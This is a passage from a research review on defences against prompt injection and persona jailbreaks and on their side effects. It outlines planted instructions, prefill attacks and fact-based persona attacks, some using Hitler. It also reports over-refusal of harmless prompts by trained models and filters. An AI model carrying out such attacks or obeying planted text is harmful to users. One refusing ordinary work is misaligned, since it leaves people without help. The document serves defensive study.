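−log σ( β · log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β · log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)] )

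where p is the trained model's probability, p₀ is the original model's, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the model favours the recipe more strongly than it originally did. This is a simplified form of adversarial training, with alterations prepared in advance instead of a search for the worst one.

Attacks that search for effective wording succeeded against Llama 3 8B up to 97% of the time without a defence, 45% after StruQ and 8% after SecAlign. The model's AlpacaEval win rate fell by about 4.5 percentage points with StruQ but did not fall with SecAlign.

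But neither method forces the model to use the channel to decide which instruction to follow. In SecAlign's training prompts, the real instruction always comes first and the planted one comes at the end of the data. A model that answers the first request and ignores the last one fits these examples as well as a model that checks the source. AlpacaEval is unlikely to distinguish the two, since its prompts generally contain a single task. The same ambiguity arises when every training pair is marked "same".

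### Two harmless questions in one prompt

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless questions in the same prompt and scored the answers separately. These are the results for MMLU questions, in percent:

| Model | First question refused | First question correct | Second question refused | Second question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
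| Llama 3 | 0.5 | 68.0 | 4.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0 | 60.0 | 90.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5 | 55.0 | 34.0 | 29.5 |
| Mistral | 2.7 | 45.5 | 2.3 | 48.6 |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4 | 29.9 | 62.2 | 19.1 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1 | 30.8 | 89.6 | 3.8 |

The trained models mostly attempted the first question and often refused the second. When a prompt had five questions, Mistral trained with StruQ refused each question more often than the one before. StruQ and SecAlign train models to answer one task and ignore the other, not to refuse, so some of these refusals may be closer to skipped questions.

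Accuracy on the first question also fell, by 8 to 16 percentage points, and refusals explain little of the drop. Llama 3 wrote much shorter replies after StruQ training, so it may have reasoned less before answering.

Li and colleagues also tested 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". Llama 3 refused 7% of them before training, 12% after StruQ and 16% after SecAlign. For Mistral, the figures were 3%, 15% and 0%. The paper's headline increase of up to 50 points comes from separate filters that screen prompts before they reach the model. One filter, LakeraGuard, rejected 9% of ordinary safe prompts and 59% of those with trigger words. When the researchers removed the words, it still rejected 48%, so the words accounted for only about 11 of the 50 points.

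Their test of unfamiliar topics is less informative, partly because they didn't compare the results with those for familiar topics. Mistral's average accuracy on GPQA, MMLU and a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 23% to 12% with StruQ and to 10% with SecAlign. But all but one of the averages match those from the two-question test, apart from rounding, so much of the decline probably comes from the models neglecting the second questions.

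### Moving the planted instruction

A larger model learned a similar shortcut. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained Llama 3.3 70B with the planted instruction always at the end of the data. When they then gave it a system prompt with several instructions, followed by a user's request to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, the model returned an empty reply. The user's request was the last instruction in the prompt, where the planted instruction had been during training.

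The improved recipe, Meta-SecAlign, makes two changes. It puts the planted instruction at the start of the data in 45% of training examples and at the end in the rest. It also takes the training replies from the original model, which answers the real task and the planted task separately. The next table compares versions of this training on AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools such as email and banking, and on two knowledge tests. All figures are percentages.

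| Position of planted instruction | Source of replies | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 59.8 | 14.7 | 67.7 | 50.0 |
| End | Original model | 15.5 | 0 | 59.9 | 38.9 |
| Start or end | Original model | 84.5 | 1.9 | 67.6 | 48.0 |
| Start or end | text-davinci-003 | 15.5 | 0 | 68.1 | 50.5 |
| Start or end | GPT-5 | 57.7 | 7.7 | 67.3 | 49.5 |

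Varying the position restored the knowledge scores, but the agent also had to be trained on replies in its own style. Replies from GPT-5, a much stronger model, gave worse results than the original model's own. Irpan and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Gemini on another model's replies. The rise in completed tasks from 59.8% to 84.5% occurred only with Llama 3.3, which often failed to produce a usable tool call before training. Three other models lost one or two points on AgentDojo.

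Other recent work also finds that the side effects depend on the training method. *RAISED* (2026) measured how much training against prompt injection changed Gemma 4 12B's replies to 500 harmless questions. Ordinary fine-tuning and preference optimization shifted the model's output probabilities, while self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, kept them close to the original. *SecPO* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46.9% before Meta-SecAlign training and 47.3% after it on six tests of instruction following, science and mathematics.

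### Answering an example instead of the question

The improved recipe still severely reduced accuracy when prompts contained worked examples. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the released Meta-SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B and a version of gpt-oss-20b that they trained with a similar recipe. They used the standard few-shot format, in which one message contains several answered questions followed by a new one. The prompts contained no attack, and the researchers marked all the text as trusted. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy is in percent.

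| Test and number of examples | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama, Meta-SecAlign | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-20b, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 93.0 | 92.2 | 91.4 | 93.3 |
| GSM8K, 1 | 93.7 | 2.0 | 93.6 | 70.9 |
| GSM8K, 8 | 95.7 | 68.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| MMLU, none | 84.5 | 84.5 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| MMLU, 5 | 82.8 | 28.4 | 82.3 | 54.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, none | 67.8 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 71.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, 5 | 56.3 | 16.1 | 68.3 | 59.4 |

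Shilov and colleagues read the Llama model's replies and found that it often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. The scores fit this explanation. An answer to the wrong question has about a 25% chance of matching the right letter on MMLU, which has four options per question, and about a 10% chance on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. On GSM8K, it would almost never match the right number. If the model was otherwise as accurate as before, all three of its lowest scores imply that it answered an example roughly nine times in ten.

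The model could still learn from examples when the researchers put each one in its own exchange between user and assistant. With this layout, its five-shot accuracy was 81.7% on MMLU (83.6% for the original model) and 54.0% on MMLU-Pro (59.1% for the original). Shilov and colleagues say the Meta-SecAlign evaluation used this layout, which would explain why it found almost no loss on MMLU-Pro.

This is the most direct evidence that training for insensitivity can damage in-context learning. Most of the damage occurred because the model often failed to recognize which question to answer when the examples and the question were in a single message. It could still use the examples when the layout separated them from the question. A strict bound on attention would instead make it harder to pick out the relevant example.

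### Missing later instructions

The same model also missed instructions in longer conversations. Shilov and colleagues built 100 conversations in which the user gave three unrelated instructions, one per turn. One turn also included data marked as untrusted, such as the name of a dish, which the model needed for that turn's task. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reply did what the user had asked.

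The original Llama model succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases on every turn. After Meta-SecAlign training, the success rate fell to 43% on the second turn when that turn contained the data, and to 75% on the third turn when the data was there instead. It also fell on turns with no untrusted text. When the data came in the first turn, the success rate was 71% on the second turn and 82% on the third.

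In one conversation, the user first asks what people eat in Thailand, and the model answers well. The user then asks how to prepare "the given food" and gives chocolate chip cookies as the data. The model ignores the cookies and writes a recipe for pad thai. When the user next asks why it's a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model says, "Now, let's get back to cooking," and continues with the pad thai.

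In another example, the user first asks for a video title based on a description of a study about exercise. The user then asks about the differences between two programming languages, and later how long it takes to become an accountant. Each time, the model suggests video titles on the new subject, obstinately treating the new message as more data for the first instruction.

Varying the planted instruction's position may not have prevented this because the real instruction still comes first, even when the planted one is at the start of the data. A model could therefore fit the training examples by carrying out the earliest request and treating everything after it as data. The model doesn't always follow this rule, since on AgentDojo it obeys user requests that come after the system prompt. But a tendency to follow it would explain both why the model answered the example questions and why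 it missed later instructions.

Shilov and colleagues also blame the narrow training data, which consist of single-turn tasks. They expect that adding conversations, prompts with several instructions and more varied layouts would help, and they don't claim that such failures are inevitable.

### Labels from outside the text

The text of a prompt sometimes doesn't show who wrote an instruction. Suppose the clerk pastes in an email and then types, "List tomorrow's appointments." An outsider could end an email with the same sentence. If the software joins everything into one string, the two prompts are identical, and no model can respond correctly to both. However, the software can usually distinguish what the clerk typed from what came from the email. If it labels each token with its source, the model doesn't have to infer the source from the wording.

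StruQ and SecAlign already supply such labels through their channel markers, but training can change how the model responds to anything in the prompt, including position and wording. The method that Shilov and colleagues propose, Heads of Security, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a set of gates that depend on the labels. Each token is trusted, untrusted or part of the template that formats the conversation. When a token with label a attends to one with label b, the attention score becomes

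q·k/√d + log σ(g)

where g is a learned number for that attention head and that pair of labels. Adding log σ(g) to the score multiplies the attention weight by σ(g), a number between 0 and 1, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If a head gives equal weight to the clerk's request and a planted sentence, gates of 0.9 and 0.1 change the split from 50–50 to 90–10. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, and there are nine pairs of labels, so the method trains 46,080 numbers. Meta-SecAlign trains 349 million.

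If every token has the same label, the gates cancel out and the model behaves exactly like the original. In the few-shot tests, only the template tokens had a different label, so the gates had little to change. With the gates, Llama scored 93.2% on GSM8K with one example, 82.4% on five-shot MMLU and 54.8% on five-shot MMLU-Pro, all within two points of the original model. In the three-turn conversations, it stayed near 100%. The gates learned from the same kind of single-turn data as Meta-SecAlign, so narrow data alone doesn't explain Meta-SecAlign's losses, and how much of the model training could change also mattered.

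The gates achieved this without reducing protection. Shilov and colleagues trained separate models to write attacks, and the most effective one succeeded 99% of the time against the original Llama, 82% against Meta-SecAlign and 1% against the gated model. Another attack, given full access to the weights and enough computing power, still defeated a gated version of gpt-oss-20b in at least half of the test cases.

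Each head also needs its own gates. When every head's attention to untrusted text was reduced by the same amount, gpt-oss-20b completed 51% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 60% for learned gates that let slightly fewer attacks succeed. With the learned gates, some heads gave more attention to untrusted text, and these heads seemed to help the model detect planted instructions.

The gated Llama did lose ability on AgentDyn, a test of agents in settings such as shopping and software projects. With no attack, it completed 18% of tasks, down from 34%, whereas Meta-SecAlign raised the figure to 42%. Labels also can't show which outside instructions the user wants followed. Someone who asks an agent to install a program may expect it to follow the steps on the program's website. *RAISED* lists failure to finish such tasks as one of the two main drawbacks of training against prompt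 injection.

### Ignoring planted text or processing it

A model can resist a planted instruction by treating it as data or by ignoring it. When translating, a model must treat it as data, because omitting the sentence would be an error. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 tests that distinguish these outcomes. In one, the model must list the universities in a document that contains the planted question "What state is Stanford University in?" If the model answers "California", it carried out the planted request. If it includes Stanford in the list, it treated the question as data, and if it leaves Stanford out, it ignored the question.

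Security here is the share of cases in which the model doesn't carry out the planted request, and fidelity is the share in which it doesn't ignore the planted text. For Llama 3.3 70B, SecAlign training raised security from 47.8% to 99.3% but lowered fidelity from 96.5% to 71.0%. No tested model or defence scored near the top on both.

After SecAlign training, Llama processed 70% of the planted texts as data, up from 57%, so the drop in fidelity makes the training look worse than it was. The trained model correctly processed 55% of the texts whose requests the original model had carried out. Another defence, DefensiveTokens, made Llama 3.1 8B almost as secure as SecAlign did, but the model ignored the planted text 54% of the time, compared with 26% after SecAlign.

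Tests of Meta-SecAlign also suggest that this kind of training can make a model better at treating instructions as data. Chen and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite 804 commands more clearly, with each command supplied as data. The original model did this correctly 20% of the time, and the trained model did so 79% of the time.

How much suppression is acceptable depends on what the model is for. Hermon and colleagues consider a system that must either keep or drop a suspicious passage. If α is the chance that the passage is unsafe, dropping it is better when

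α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

where C_fid is the cost of losing harmless text and C_sec is the cost of carrying out a planted instruction. For an agent that can make payments, a planted instruction might cost nine times as much as lost text, so the agent should drop anything with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. For a translator with the opposite costs, the threshold would be 90%.

This formula assumes that the system can't both keep planted text and refuse to obey it, but further training made one model better at doing both. Hermon and colleagues took the SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained it to prefer processing planted text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. They trained it on translation, counting and listing, then tested it on editing documents. The share of planted passages it ignored fell from 54% to 17%, and the share it obeyed fell from 1.1% to 0.7%.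 The tests used fixed attacks, so a determined attacker might do better. Even so, much of the model's original tendency to ignore planted text came from earlier training that taught it not to obey such text without teaching it to keep the text as content.

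## Keeping a model's character steady while leaving it steerable

A prompt can also change the character a model plays. The hospital clerk might ask for a leaflet in the voice of a cheerful nurse, while an attacker might ask the model to answer as a criminal who helps with anything. Developers want the model to be able to play the nurse but still keep its values when the attacker asks for the criminal. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, so there is little evidence on whether improving one harms the other.

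### Matching attention and MLP activations

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares two new methods with BCT, which trains a model on its saved replies to clean prompts, and ACT, which matches the model's activations.

**Attention consistency training (AttCT)** compares how each attention head distributes its weight with and without the added text. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

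½ · Σ P log(P/M) + ½ · Σ Q log(Q/M)

averaged over heads, tokens and layers. Suppose a head splits its attention 90–10 between two words in the clean prompt and 50–50 once the text is added. M is then 70–30, and the loss is about 0.10. It is zero when the distributions match and can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

**MLP consistency training (MLPCT)** works on the other main part of a transformer layer, the MLP, which processes each token separately after attention has gathered information from the rest of the prompt. If h and h̃ are the MLP's internal activations with and without the clean prompt's added text removed, that is, on the clean and altered prompts, the loss is

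1 − cos(h̃, h)

averaged over layers and the tokens the prompts share. Training changes only the attention weights, so the model has to reduce this loss by changing what information reaches the MLP.

Both methods worked well against sycophancy. Averaged over five models, AttCT removed 98% of the influence of misleading cues on a held-out test and MLPCT removed 81%, compared with 22% for BCT. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed. But Gupta and colleagues found that AttCT makes models ignore correct suggestions as well as misleading ones.

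### Personas built from facts

Gautam and colleagues then tested all four methods against an attack that contains no instruction to play a role. The prompt contains up to 32 questions and answers about someone's birthplace, family, diet and so on, each harmless on its own. A model given enough of them may start answering as that person.

They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200 prompts with facts about Hitler, mixed with 200 ordinary instructions. They then tested it on 24 harmful figures, including Stalin and Darth Vader, and 20 harmless ones, such as Marie Curie. The table shows the percentage of times the model claimed to be the person after 32 facts, and a judge's safety rating, from 0 to 100, of its answers to questions about power.

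| Training | Harmful personas adopted | Safety score | Harmless personas adopted | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 11 | 97 | 90 |
| BCT | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| AttCT | 49 | 49 | 52 | 98 |
| MLPCT | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| ACT | 39 | 69 | 49 | 96 |

BCT gave the same results when the training facts were about Gandhi. The model had learned not to adopt anyone's identity from biographical facts, whether or not the person was harmful.

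Gautam and colleagues call BCT selective because the model's answers stayed safe with harmless personas. Judged by persona adoption, however, none of the methods was selective. Adoption fell 0.89 to 1.04 times as much for harmless personas as for harmful ones, while Gupta and colleagues' test of selectivity for cues requires a ratio of at most 0.5.

This isn't necessarily a loss of steerability, since someone who pastes in notes about Marie Curie may not want the model to become her. But a model that ignored everything before the question, including "Answer as Marie Curie", would also have a low BCT loss. The ordinary instructions in the training data may have kept the model from learning to do that, but the tests didn't include explicit requests to play a role.

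### Prefilled answers and repeated rejection

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". Such attacks raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 36 for Gemma 3 27B. After BCT, they had no effect on either model.

To defend against the prefill attack, BCT trained the model to predict, after every token of the prefill, what it would have predicted at the start of its own reply. A model that did this with all prefills would also ignore useful ones, such as an opening bracket that a developer supplies to get a particular data format. Gautam and colleagues tested the defence only on harmful prefills.

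They also studied conversations in which the user rejects 20 answers in a row with messages like "I don't think that's right, try again". By the last turn, Gemma 3 27B's replies showed strong signs of distress in 62% of conversations about everyday requests and 89% of those about maths puzzles. BCT cut both figures to zero, but after training with AttCT, MLPCT or ACT they were between 85% and 95%.

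Here BCT's target was a calm reply to the original request alone, so the model learned to answer as if the user hadn't objected. Ignoring objections is reasonable when they contain no information, which was true in every test conversation. It would be a mistake if the clerk had written, "No, the clinic closed at five that day." The model's score on MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions, fell only slightly, from 9.5 to 9.1 out of 10.

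It is unclear whether this training makes the model refuse more or fewer harmful requests, because the paper reports the same two figures, 0.49 before training and 0.87 after, as refusal rates in one place and as attack success rates in another.

### Facts before and after the question

An appendix reports how the model trained on hostile conversations, but not on personas, handled facts about five harmful figures, including Hitler and Genghis Khan. The table shows the model's average safety score and that of a control model fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary instructions.

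| Position of the facts | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 52.6 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| After the question | 77.8 | 67.8 | 48.0 |

BCT made the model more resistant when the facts came first (the score for Hitler rose from 19 to 53) and less resistant when they came last (his score fell from 85 to 46). Hitler accounted for about two thirds of the average improvement, but the decline affected all five figures. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about a third of that decline.

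Gautam and colleagues suggest that facts placed after the question resemble an instruction to play a role, and that a model trained to stay calm and cooperative under criticism also cooperates with that instruction. If they are right, training for steadiness in one situation made the model easier to steer in another. The test covered only harmful figures, so we don't know whether the model also became better at playing harmless roles, such as a nurse.

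### Keeping activations near the Assistant

Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and limits the model's activations as it answers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average when the model answered as itself. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, let them measure how far a model had moved from its default character.

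In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing. They drifted away when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. To limit this drift, the researchers used activation capping, which replaces the activations h at a layer with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed along it. If τ is 5 and h·v is 3, the formula adds 2v, which brings the value up to 5. If h·v is 7, nothing changes. Changes in h at right angles to the axis also pass through untouched, so capping limits the model's sensitivity in one direction only.

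Capping eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on instruction following (IFEval), knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so performance on new prompts might be somewhat worse. The evidence on drift in long conversations comes from individual cases. In one, Llama without capping endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but its reply with capping identified the danger and encouraged the user to seek human contact.

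Capping could interfere with roles that users legitimately request. Lu and colleagues set the floor near the average value for ordinary Assistant responses, so the formula pulls back any role that falls below it, regardless of who requested it. Requests for a particular authorial voice, such as "rougher, more ironic" prose, were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant. Capping could therefore limit a novelist's request as well as a jailbreak. *Many Are My Names* (2026) also reports internal features that shift a model between the Assistant and role-play personas, which makes this side effect more plausible.

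The researchers measured how readily models took on 50 roles while pushing their activations along the axis by a fixed amount, but not while capping them. Their only evidence about role-play under capping is a conversation in which Qwen was told to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen still took the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A developer would want this behaviour, but it is only one case.

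A floor that suits one group of users may not suit another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages.

### Characters that persist and roles that fade

Developers can also train a new default character into a model. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones, into three small models, then told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real identity. The trained characters generally survived this instruction better than characters set by a system prompt.

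Training had changed the model's default character, so its persistent sarcasm may be a correct response to being asked for its "real identity". Asking the sarcastic model for a gentle tone would test steerability better, but Maiya and colleagues don't report doing this.

Requested roles often fade during a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier research in which models drifted from their assigned instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and other work in which they eventually returned to their default style. Training a model to keep its default character more firmly might make requested roles fade sooner, but it could also make them last longer if the same training taught the model to hold whatever role it was given.

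### Steerability after ordinary post-training

Chat models can lose some steerability before anyone trains them to resist attacks. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) studies in-context steerability, which it defines as the ability to override prior expectations using new information in the prompt. For example, a model might have to predict someone's answer to a survey question from that person's earlier answers.

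One study compared pretrained models from three families with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On tests of general ability, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two.

Some of the losses in accuracy were small. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to 2%. The tuned model chose the right answer almost as often but was far too confident when it was wrong.

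These models had gone through ordinary post-training, which is mainly meant to make them useful assistants. So a chatbot can be hard to steer even without robustness training.

Sorensen and colleagues recovered much of the loss by training pretrained models on data from more than 40 sources. Each example contained several outputs from the same person or process, and the model learned to predict each one from those before it. In 15 held-out multiple-choice comparisons, the resulting models matched the pretrained models' accuracy in ten, exceeded it in three and fell below it in two. However, they often ignored requirements such as "In five words", which shows that a model can learn a person's preferences well from examples and still follow instructions poorly.

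Ordinary chat models have much less trouble taking on a trait that the prompt names. *DIAL* (2026) prompted Gemma 2 9B to show one of seven traits, including humour, apathy and optimism. The prompts raised the model's average trait score from 12.1 to 92.6 out of 100, while the coherence of its answers fell from 98.3 to 84.2. The score for "evil" rose from 0 to 99.5, so the model took on this unwanted trait as readily as harmless ones.

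### Steady accuracy and better role-play

In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured a form of stability and role-play on the same models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school mathematics in several ways, then tested it on harder problems under 16 personas. They calculated stability by dividing the model's accuracy under the worst persona by its accuracy under the best. They used a separate test, PersonaGym, to rate from 1 to 5 how consistently the model stayed in a requested role.

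| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Stability | Role consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 0.62 | 3.19 |
| Written solutions | 34.6 | 0.81 | 2.53 |
| Same solutions, personas in prompts | 34.2 | 0.88 | 2.88 |
| Solutions in each persona's style | 37.4 | 0.59 | 3.31 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 46.8 | 0.68 | 3.06 |
| Same rewards, personas in prompts | 47.1 | 0.82 | 3.41 |

The third row resembles consistency training, because the model learned to give the same solution whatever its persona. It became more stable than the original model but worse at role-play. The loss seems to have come from imitating plain solutions rather than from learning to ignore personas, because the model trained on the same solutions without personas was even worse at role-play.

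Rewarding correct answers under many personas improved both measures. Oh and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a persona makes some styles of answer more likely. After training, the probability of style s is proportional to

π(s) · [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ(s)]

where π(s) is its original probability, μ(s) is the chance of a correct answer in that style, and β controls how closely the model must stick to its original behaviour. With β = 0.5, a style that is right 80% of the time gets a factor of 6.1, and one that is right 20% of the time gets 2.3. If they started out equally likely, their probabilities would become 73% and 27%. The reward therefore suppresses a style only to the extent that it causes mistakes, so a model can keep talking like a pirate if it gets the sums right.

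The differences in role consistency are small, and the paper gives no error ranges for them. Stability here means steady accuracy in mathematics, which doesn't show that a model would refuse to act like a criminal.

None of these studies tested the same trained model for both resistance to harmful personas and compliance with explicit requests for harmless ones. Gautam and colleagues came closest. They tested harmful and harmless figures, but their prompts supplied facts without asking the model to take on a role. Adding requests such as "Explain radioactivity as Marie Curie would" would show whether BCT had taught the model to resist only unwanted personas or to refuse every role.
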